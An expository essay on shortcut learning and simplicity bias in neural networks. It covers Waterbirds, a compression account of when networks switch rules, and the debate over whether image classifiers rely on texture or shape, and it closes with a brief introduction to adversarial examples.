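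These results all depend on features that the experimenters placed side by side. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early evidence came from partly artificial images like these because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

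### Predictive features and available features

The network relied on the noisy linear feature even though that feature predicted the label less reliably, so something other than accuracy must have favored it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) names the two properties involved: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

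One synthetic dataset varies a feature's predictiveness separately from its availability, or how easy it is to extract from the input. Each example comes from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature, both spread across an input of 100 numbers. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90 percent of the time. The shortcut is equally or less predictive, but multiplying its contribution to the input makes it more available. Passing a feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations can make it harder to extract.

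The two features were correlated, so even a statistically ideal classifier might use the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. When both features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favored it even though it was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time but had 64 times the weight in the input, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a clear one.

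The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape was a clue to the class. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, and if that shape was large enough, it did so even when the smaller one's color was the better clue. Size may be part of the reason networks classify photographs by their backgrounds, or by texture, which often covers more of an image than an object's outline.

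Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias mathematically, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Write $a$ for a feature's availability and $\mu$ for how far its average in each class lies from zero, which grows with predictivity. In their approximation, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}.$$

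A linear network has no such preference. For a shortcut that is right 85 percent of the time and a core feature that is right 90 percent of the time, the values of $\mu$ are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the formula predicts a bias toward the shortcut once it is about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In the derivation, the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be tiny near the threshold.

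### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), combines the easy and hard features in one scene, as most photographs do, but with control over how often they match. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a new background. *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives the details. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. In training, 95 percent of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

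The dataset has 4,795 images, so if all of them were used for training, only about 240 would show a bird on the wrong background. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a network with ordinary training correctly classified 60 percent of the birds on the wrong background. Group DRO, which trains the network to do well on its worst group, raised that to 83 percent. But Group DRO needed labels for both the bird and the background in every training image, so someone has to identify the shortcut and label it before training starts.

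The intended rule is clearer for these images than for the digits and vehicles, because the class names refer to the birds. But *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a known error in the labels, which list three species of landbirds as waterbirds. A network that had learned the intended rule would be marked wrong on all three. The paper also changed which species made up the mismatched group at test time, and the accuracy of one remedy that had done well on the original test fell by about 34.7 percent. Identifying the mismatched images for a method therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to recognize birds in general.

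Hermann and colleagues used these images to test whether networks rely on the background only because it predicts the label well. They kept the bird 99 percent predictive and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier, which suggests that the background is also more available than the bird. Accuracy on these images rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or color from the background. Networks already trained on a large, general collection of photographs showed the same pattern.

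People know what "waterbird" means before they look at the first image, whereas a new network has only two arbitrary labels. Comparing their answers therefore doesn't show that networks are naturally more inclined than people to classify by the background. If the classes were just called A and B, some people might classify the images by the water too.

A network that uses the background might still have learned about the birds, so retraining a small part of it could be enough. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the part responsible for the shortcut. They trained pairs of networks together, with some layers shared between the two. The remaining layers of one network learned from images that contained a shortcut, and those of the other learned from images that did not. They did this for Waterbirds, celebrity portraits in which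 hair color was correlated with gender, and CIFAR photographs with a digit watermark in the corner.

No single block of layers accounted for all of the lost accuracy. The early layers contributed mainly by learning the shortcut, and the later layers mainly by losing features that would have been useful without it. The distribution of the damage across layers varied greatly with the dataset and the type of network, so Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that a fix aimed at particular layers would work in general.

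### When more data makes a network switch

In all these experiments, the size of the training set was part of the background. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it helps determine which rule wins. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts the labels poorly. If the rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits and there are $N$ training examples, then, leaving out the bits that no rule can save, the cost is

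$$\text{total cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's predictions are worse than the best possible ones. The total includes the rule's length only once, but inaccuracy adds bits for every example. With little data, a short, inaccurate rule gives the smallest total. As $N$ grows, the accurate rule eventually gives a smaller total despite its length.

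Measuring the length of a rule again requires choosing a language, and Marty and colleagues use the network itself. Suppose someone sends the labels one at a time to a receiver who can see the images. The receiver retrains a network on the examples labeled so far and uses it to predict the next label. Each label takes many bits to send at first, because the predictions are poor, but the number falls as the network learns and eventually levels off. They add up the bits sent above that final level and use the total as the length of the rule. A rule is therefore short if this kind of network can learn it from few examples.

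The ease of learning each feature was measured on its own, with the other features scrambled, and then used to predict the outcome when the features compete. This makes the prediction informative, even though predicting what a network learns from how easily it learns it is somewhat circular.

In one test, networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not. The images came from two sources. High digits were red and low digits were green in one source, and the colors were reversed in the other. When 75 percent of the images came from the first source, color predicted the correct label 75 percent of the time. Networks trained on little data relied on color, while networks trained on more data relied on the digit's shape.

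A second version included a more complicated alternative to the digit rule. Both sources now contributed equally, so color alone did not predict the label, and random label changes meant that the digit was right only 85 percent of the time. But the last column of pixels held a watermark that identified the source, drawn from 50 patterns for each source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could get every label right by taking the exclusive-or of source and color. Networks relied on the digit at first and moved to the watermarks when the training set was large enough.

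Marty and colleagues then varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and compared the predicted and actual training set sizes at which networks switched rules. The correlation was 0.976. The main difference was that real networks switched gradually, using a bit of both features around the switch, whereas in the theory they switch abruptly from one rule to the other.

The result is impressive for such a simple formula, but it comes from small networks with two hidden layers on an easy task. The experiments were kept small because estimating the length of a rule requires training many networks from scratch. The theory also assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate features, but in a photograph of a bird, for example, it isn't obvious where one feature stops and the next begins.

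### The crossover, worked through

The formula gives the size of the training set at which a learner should switch from a shortcut to the intended rule:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

Suppose the shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and uses 0.10 extra bits per label, while the intended rule takes 5,000 bits and uses 0.02 extra bits per label. The intended rule is 4,800 bits longer but saves 0.08 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description above $N = 4{,}800 / 0.08 = 60{,}000$ examples.

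A third rule, also invented, memorizes where each example came from. It takes 25,000 bits and wastes nothing. The totals in bits are as follows.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Memorizing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 5,200 | 25,000 |
| 60,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 | 25,000 |
| 500,000 | 50,200 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 200,200 | 45,000 | 25,000 |

The learner should prefer the intended rule when it has between 60,000 and 1,000,000 examples. With more, it should switch to a more complicated rule that fits the training sources better but may fail on a new one. Marty and colleagues describe such a range, in which the learner prefers the robust rule, and draw the surprising conclusion that limiting the data can sometimes protect that rule. They tested the two ends of the range in separate versions of the digit task.

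There may be no range of dataset sizes in which the learner prefers the intended rule. If the memorizing rule took only 6,000 bits, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to memorizing at 58,000 examples, and the intended rule would never require the fewest total bits.

The denominator matters most when the shortcut errs no more often than the intended rule in training. The longer rule then saves nothing per label, so no amount of similar data makes the learner switch to it. This is true of the blue circles and red squares, and of the zeros above automobiles.

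A few counterexamples quickly change this. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that both rules start out perfect and someone then makes the shortcut fail on one training example in a hundred. The shortcut then needs about 0.08 more bits per label, and the switch to the other rule comes at about 59,000 examples, of which only about 590 contradict the shortcut.

The account also roughly explains some of the earlier results. In the noisy experiment by Shah and colleagues, the linear feature gave no information about the class of one example in ten. Using it therefore leaves 0.1 bits per label unexplained, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If the account is right, a rule based on the slabs must have required at least 4,000 more bits than the linear one in those networks. On Waterbirds, using the background leaves at most 0.29 bits per label unexplained, or about 1,400 bits over 4,795 images.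 A rule for recognizing waterbirds of every species would have to require very few bits to beat that.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other images could help a network switch from the easy rule to the hard one sooner. A pretrained network would already contain much of the structure the hard rule needs, so the rule would take fewer additional bits to describe. They did not test this.

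### Training models to disagree

Plain ensembles failed on the noisy data because every network learned the same thing. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty to make the models learn different things. For each input, the method calculates how strongly each model's output responds to a small change in each part of the image, then penalizes similar patterns of response across models. If this worked perfectly on the joined images, one model would use the digit and another would have to fit the labels using the vehicle. Features that occupy the same pixels, such as an object's color and shape, may be harder to separate this way.

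The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut or label it in the training images, which is an advantage over Group DRO. Its reported results on images with a built-in bias were better than those of any previous method, and a later version needed fewer models.

But after training, someone still has to choose among models that all fit the same data, and that takes information the data doesn't provide. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their view generalizing to new kinds of input requires something beyond more examples from the same source, such as data from several environments or pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that matters. Their method produces a short list of models instead of leaving the choice hidden in training, which is useful if a person can recognize the right model from how it behaves.

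### Shortcut saturation

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) describe a setting where it backfires to follow the usual advice of balancing the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The correct label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

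They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in training and tested the models on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. A training run counted as a success if the model got all of them right at any checkpoint. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
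| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A more reliable shortcut made the smallest model less likely to learn the hard rule, as one would expect, but the larger model learned it only when the shortcut's reliability differed from chance. When the shortcut was based on the first number in the sequence instead of the largest, the two-layer, two-head model again succeeded in 77 percent of runs at the highest setting and in none at the balanced one. In a three-class variant, where guessing is right a third of the time, that model succeeded in about 90 percent of runs when the shortcut was either clearly more or clearly less reliable than a guess, and never when it was exactly as reliable.

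Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the model soon classifies the examples that follow the shortcut with high confidence, so they produce almost no further adjustment to the weights, while the exceptions keep producing large adjustments. In the two-layer, two-head model, by the end of training with a 90 percent shortcut, the exceptions contributed on average about 17 times as much to these adjustments as the other examples. In a model with enough capacity, this imbalance may reorganize the network around the correct rule.

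The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational, as the paper acknowledges. In the smallest model, the exceptions contributed nearly nine times as much, but the model kept using the shortcut.

The shortcut can't be causing the failures at 50 percent, because it carries no information at that setting. A simpler explanation is that the parity of a sum is a highly sensitive rule, which makes it very hard for a network to learn from scratch. An imbalance may help the model start learning it. If so, the experiment is as much about learning parity as about escaping shortcuts, and its results might not apply to datasets of birds and backgrounds, where a network can learn the intended rule without that help.

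The result also fits poorly with the compression account. A shortcut that is right half the time leaves a full bit per label to encode, compared with about 0.47 bits for one that is right 90 percent of the time, so a learner should abandon the useless shortcut sooner, but the two-layer models abandoned it later. The compression account assumes that the learner finds the rule that compresses the data best, whereas gradient descent has to reach that rule in small steps, and for parity those steps may be the main difficulty.

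Using saturation as a remedy requires knowing the shortcut in advance, to set how often it holds, and having correctly labeled exceptions to it. It also requires knowing that the model is large enough, and the size needed varied between tasks. On one of the three-class tasks, larger models even did worse than smaller ones. Success was also sometimes temporary. When Chou and Hoang used a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 runs with a 90 percent shortcut reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later fell back to roughly the score the shortcut alone would give.

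## Texture and shape in image recognition

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur. Sorting by outline and sorting by texture give the same answer on most ordinary photographs, so you can't tell from a network's accuracy on them which rule it learned. This is the same problem as with the blue circles and red squares, except that nobody added the second cue on purpose.

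### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) separated the two rules using cue-conflict images, in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another. The images were made with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their textures came from pictures crowded with bottles.

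All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category and left out the pairings where the two matched, leaving 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted.

The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Ten people saw the same images, each for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

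The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A cat with elephant skin was still a cat to nearly everyone, but usually an elephant to the networks.

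The human result agrees with older work on how children learn words. In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that young children who learn a name for an unfamiliar object tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape, even if their size or texture differs. This is an extension in the sense used here, since a single named object is compatible with many meanings of the word.

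People also find it hard to ignore shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, the participants still showed a substantial shape bias, and their typical answer took about a tenth of a second longer. Telling people to ignore the textures changed almost nothing.

### Removing texture from the training images

One explanation for the networks' answers is that texture was enough for the task they had learned. Earlier researchers had built networks called BagNets, which process an image only in small patches and combine the results without regard to where each patch was. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right ImageNet class for 70 percent of images. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 86 percent, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The images are 224 pixels on a side,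 so even the larger patch covers about a fiftieth of the area.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the large shapes but removed the link between texture and class. BagNets did badly on the new images, which suggests that the repainting did remove the texture cues. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 percent, up from 22 percent. Its training started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs, so it unlearned a texture rule.

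The network trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five guesses for only 16 percent of the repainted images, while the network trained on repainted images did so for 83 percent of ordinary photographs. We would expect this if the first network had learned a shortcut and the second a rule that works on both kinds of image. The second network was also more resistant to most distortions, although blurring reduced its accuracy more than the first network's.

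Geirhos and colleagues described the texture rule as possibly "a version of Occam's razor". A network that can solve the task with texture doesn't need to learn much else. Their experiment shows that texture was sufficient and that networks used it, but not that a texture rule is simpler for a network than a shape rule. The next set of experiments gives some reason to doubt that it is simpler.

### Is shape harder for a network to learn?

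Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is inherently easier to learn than shape by training networks on images in which the two conflicted. One copy of each network was trained to name the shape and another to name the texture. If texture were easier, the second copy should have learned faster or from fewer examples.

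The cleanest version used figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture. The same 26 letters appear in both roles, so identifying the large letter and identifying the small ones are equally solvable tasks in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training.

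On these figures, shape is no more complicated than texture by Marty and colleagues' measure, the number of examples a network needs to learn a rule. Photographs could be different. A letter keeps the same shape apart from a modest rotation, but a cat's outline changes whenever the cat moves, while its fur looks much the same. Each copy also had only one cue that predicted its labels, so the test doesn't show which cue a network uses when both predict the labels.

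Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from training on ImageNet. One possible cause they examined was random cropping, a routine step in which the network sees a random piece of each photograph, covering 8 to 100 percent of its area. A crop that shows only a cat's flank keeps the fur but loses the outline, which makes shape a less reliable clue. When they used center crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, and it also rose in three other networks.

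They also altered half the training images by distorting the colors, blurring the images or adding noise, reasoning that people see objects under far more varied conditions than ImageNet contains. The effects of the changes added up, and each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
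| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colors | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Altering 75% of images instead of half | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five points as the shape bias rose. Texture helps identify what is in a photograph, and some ImageNet classes may require it. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, several with similar outlines, and its makers may have wanted a rule that uses fur to distinguish them. However, ImageNet's labels can't fully explain the texture bias, because Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias in a network trained on a different collection, Open Images.

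Changing the network's architecture had less effect on shape bias. Three versions of CORnet, a network modeled on the primate visual system, had shape biases of 15, 37 and 20 percent. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets each position draw on nearby positions according to their content, left the bias almost unchanged, at 20 percent compared with 23 for convolution. Training without class labels raised the shape bias in some cases and lowered it in others. The best such method for ResNet-50 reached 37 percent, but training with labels on the same altered images reached 40.

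The networks also contained more information about shape than their answers reflected. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or texture category of a cue-conflict image from the networks' internal activity. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the classifiers were right 78 percent of the time for shape and 66 percent for texture. With ResNet-50, they were right 66 percent of the time for shape and 81 percent for texture. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Shape was harder to identify from later layers. The texture bias therefore comes partly from which information the final layers use.

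### Data or inductive bias

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger used the example of the colored shapes and said that the outcome depends on which rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. One reader objected in the comments that the data matter more. The reader argued that networks use texture because random crops are generally too small to show a consistent shape, and that they reliably learn shape, as people do, once the crops keep more of the image. The reader added that a network modeled on primate vision uses texture too, so the design of ordinary networks is probably not the cause of the texture bias.

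Hubinger answered that it makes little sense to ask whether the data or the inductive bias matters more, because with either one fixed, a suitable choice of the other could produce nearly any rule. He also said that the relevant biases need not be unique to artificial networks, since people must also have a simplicity bias in order to generalize. He used this point to argue that sharing such a bias with people doesn't make an AI system safe.

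Hubinger is right that neither factor alone determines the rule, but researchers can measure how far the shape bias moves when they change one factor and hold the other fixed. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, changing the training images moved ResNet-50's shape bias by 43 points, much more than any change of architecture or training objective they tried. This supports the reader's view, at least for the range of changes in the study.

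However, the specific claim about crops is too strong. If every crop size between 8 and 100 percent is equally likely, the average crop keeps 54 percent of the photograph, so many crops show most of the object. More importantly, none of the four networks with center crops had a shape bias above 38 percent. ResNet-50 passed 50 percent only after the researchers also distorted the colors, blurred the images and added noise.

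The example in the talk was about color rather than texture, and the evidence on color is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Samuel Ritter and others in which networks, like children, gave shape more weight than color, and a later study that found the opposite. Hubinger's statement that networks always sort by color is therefore not a general rule for photographs, although it could still hold for simple colored shapes.

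### Objections to the cue-conflict test

For several years, most of the discussion took the texture bias itself for granted and asked where it came from. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead questioned whether the cue-conflict images had shown one at all. They made three objections to the design:

- The "texture" in these images also includes color and pieces of shape. An image with a chair texture, for example, can contain recognizable parts of chairs.
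- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is much more of it in the image than there is of the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes. This could have nudged them toward shape, especially when they were unsure.

The original study offers some support for the second objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. This result also fits the earlier finding that networks rely too much on larger features.

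The third objection is harder to assess. Geirhos and colleagues told some people to answer by texture, and these people still tended to choose the shape. But they presumably clicked on the same icons, so this control doesn't resolve the objection. Icons alone seem unlikely to have produced a figure of 96 percent, particularly since the work on children's words did not use icons.

Burgert and colleagues also argued that a conflict test measures only which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. A network could favor texture in such a test and still recognize ordinary objects well without it. The researchers therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

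The researchers took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To remove texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that keeps strong edges. To disrupt global shape (the overall arrangement of an object), they cut each image into nine square tiles and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape (the form of an object's parts), they used 36 tiles. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph and chose its category from a list of written names instead of icons.

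| Share of normal accuracy kept | Without texture | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | not much affected | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | | 65% |

Shuffling nine tiles did little harm to the standard ResNet-50, which kept 83 percent of its accuracy. Shuffling 36 tiles hurt both people and networks more than any other change, and it hurt the standard network by far the most. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same basic design, so the improvement from 28 to 62 percent came from the training recipe.

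This is good evidence against the idea that CNNs recognize objects by texture alone. Shuffling tiles leaves the texture inside each tile unchanged, so it should hardly have affected a network that relied only on texture.

The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable, because the researchers did not remove equal amounts of each. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18 percent of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between tiles that don't appear in ordinary photographs, and these may confuse networks more than people. The unequal removal doesn't affect the comparison between people and networks, though, since both saw the same shuffled images.

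Part of the dispute is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the form of a bottle as local shape. Both descriptions are compatible with a network that relies on small pieces of an object and makes little use of how they fit together.

How much networks rely on each cue also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied mostly on color, and that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did. People in those fields might not want networks to have a human-like shape bias.

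### How reliable the scores are

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the original images don't show both cues clearly. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People agreed fairly well on the shapes, at 0.73, but poorly on the textures, at 0.29.

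Someone who can't tell what a texture is supposed to be can only match the shape, so part of the human score of 96 percent may reflect textures people couldn't recognize rather than a preference for shape.

A separate problem is that the formula for shape bias ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. A network that matches the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has a shape bias of 80 percent. So does a network that matches them in 80 and 20 percent, although it recognizes both cues far better. The score can also rise only because a network has become worse at recognizing texture. The standard ResNet-50 in the study by Hermann and colleagues matched the shape in 12 percent of images and the texture in 48 percent, so about 40 percent of its answers matched neither. The later increase in shape bias came partly from a rise in shape matches to 38 percent and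 partly from a fall in texture matches to 23 percent.

The shape bias score also depends on which classes are allowed as answers. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the classes of CNNs trained on ImageNet, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent on average. When they allowed only the test categories, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, for the same networks and images.

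Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark of 6,000 images that show shape or texture clearly, and scored each cue separately. CNNs trained on ImageNet named the correct class for 46 percent of the shape images and 63 percent of the texture images. The two sets contain different classes, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture, so the gap doesn't prove that texture is easier. The benchmark is a better test of what a network can recognize than of which cue it would follow if both were present.

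The two kinds of test can also agree. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network on photographs with guidance from a second network, which had learned from a camera that records only changes in brightness and therefore mostly captures edges. The first network's shape bias rose to near the human range. Its accuracy also fell faster than an ordinary network's when the researchers shuffled the tiles of an image, as expected if it now depends more on shape. Kihara and colleagues agree with Burgert and colleagues that preferring one cue when two conflict doesn't establish reliance on it, and they treat the two tests as complementary.

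### The same pieces in a different arrangement

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether a network can recognize an object from the arrangement of its parts, which neither cue conflict nor shuffling does. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Since both pictures use the same tiles, only the arrangement can distinguish them.

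A pair counts as correct only if the network recognizes both pictures. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81. Scores varied greatly across the 86 trained networks tested, from near chance for BagNets to close to human performance for the best networks.

The clearest comparison is between two vision transformers of the same size, models that divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from any of them, however far apart. One was trained on ordinary class labels and recognized both pictures in 24 percent of pairs, while the other, SigLIP, was trained to match images with text and recognized both in 78 percent. Their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at 76 and 75 percent. DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without any labels, recognized both pictures in 61 percent of pairs.

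The published percentages are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, one for each ordered pair of different categories. With so few pairs, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between 24 and 78 percent is much too large for that.

Doshi and colleagues also tested networks that earlier researchers had trained to rely more on shape, including some that learned from the repainted ImageNet images. These networks had a much higher shape bias, but their anagram scores improved only slightly or not at all. Across all the networks, differences in shape bias accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in anagram scores. So a network can learn to favor shape over texture in the cue-conflict test without learning to use the whole shape. It may instead rely on pieces of outline. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that the classes whose shapes networks recognized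 best in the cue-conflict images were those they recognized best from edges, not from silhouettes.

To see how DINOv2 recognized whole shapes, the researchers blocked parts of its attention. Performance on the anagrams fell sharply when each patch could use only its close neighbors, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only distant patches.

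### Seeing the world as an infant does

People are born with blurry vision. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this helps explain why people use shape to recognize objects. They used decades of measurements to estimate how sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and color vision develop from birth to age 25. They then filtered a network's training images to match, making them blurred, faint and nearly colorless early in training and normal later. All the tests used normal images.

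A ResNet-50 with ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34 percent. The strongest version of the infant-like training raised this to 90 percent, compared with about 88 percent for children aged four to six. A milder version reached 70 percent and was also slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the network with ordinary training (65 percent against 63). Unlike in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a higher shape bias did not require a loss of accuracy.

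Most of the effect came from contrast. In a middle version of the training, all three changes together gave a shape bias of 85 percent, while contrast alone gave 73 percent and blur alone gave 41. Lu and colleagues suggest that the parts of an image with the strongest contrast mostly show the overall structure of objects, while faint variations mostly show texture. A learner that can't yet detect faint variations therefore has to begin with structure.

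The order of the filters also mattered, as order did with the cartoon bugs. When the researchers used the same filters in a random order, the shape bias was lower.

The study also includes one of the few comparisons with large commercial models, using images in which the layout of a natural scene forms a hidden shape. People see these shapes effortlessly. The network with infant-like training identified 36 percent of them, while GPT-4o identified 15 percent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 percent and Llama 4 Scout 12 percent, even though these models were told to look for a shape. The infant-like network also had a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images than every large model in the comparison. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better.

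The infant-like network still missed almost two-thirds of the hidden shapes. A network trained on repainted images identified only 14 percent of them despite its high shape bias, which agrees with the result from the anagrams.

### How networks still differ from people

A ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of about 20 percent or about 90 percent depending on its training images, so the claim that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture has not held up. Networks with standard ImageNet training still answer differently from people on cue-conflict images, but flaws in the images and the scoring make the size of the difference uncertain.

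People can use more kinds of visual information than standard networks can. They can tell a wolf from an elephant when the two differ only in how identical tiles are arranged, and they usually still recognize an object after its image has been cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Standard networks do worse on both tasks. Newer training methods have narrowed both gaps, but results on the hidden shapes suggest that even large models had not closed them as of 2025.

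It is less clear whether simplicity explains any of this. BagNets show that small patches are nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs, so a network with a simplicity bias might well learn to use only those patches. But the Navon figures show that a large shape is not always harder for a network to learn than a small pattern. The two vision transformers with anagram scores of 24 and 78 percent also had the same design, so a bias that comes from the design alone can't explain the difference between them. A proper test of the simplicity explanation would measure how many examples a network needs to learn each rule on real photographs, as Marty and colleagues did for digits and watermarks.

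If people and networks do rank texture and shape differently, the ranking depends heavily on what each has seen. Most of the remedies worked because researchers knew they wanted shape and made texture less reliable. The infant-like training is a partial exception. Lu and colleagues did choose the strongest version for its high shape bias, but they chose the milder version for its accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it still had twice the shape bias of the normally trained network.

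## Predictive features that people cannot see

People can recognize whether a network has used texture or shape because both are visible, but networks also respond to patterns that people don't notice. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to see, so that a network gets it wrong. To make one, an attacker calculates how the network's output depends on each pixel, changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that favors a wrong answer, and repeats this while keeping the total change below a limit. The standard version of this procedure, projected gradient descent, can reduce an ordinary image network's accuracy from about 95 percent to almost zero. The altered images often cause errors in other networks too, including ones the attacker never examined.

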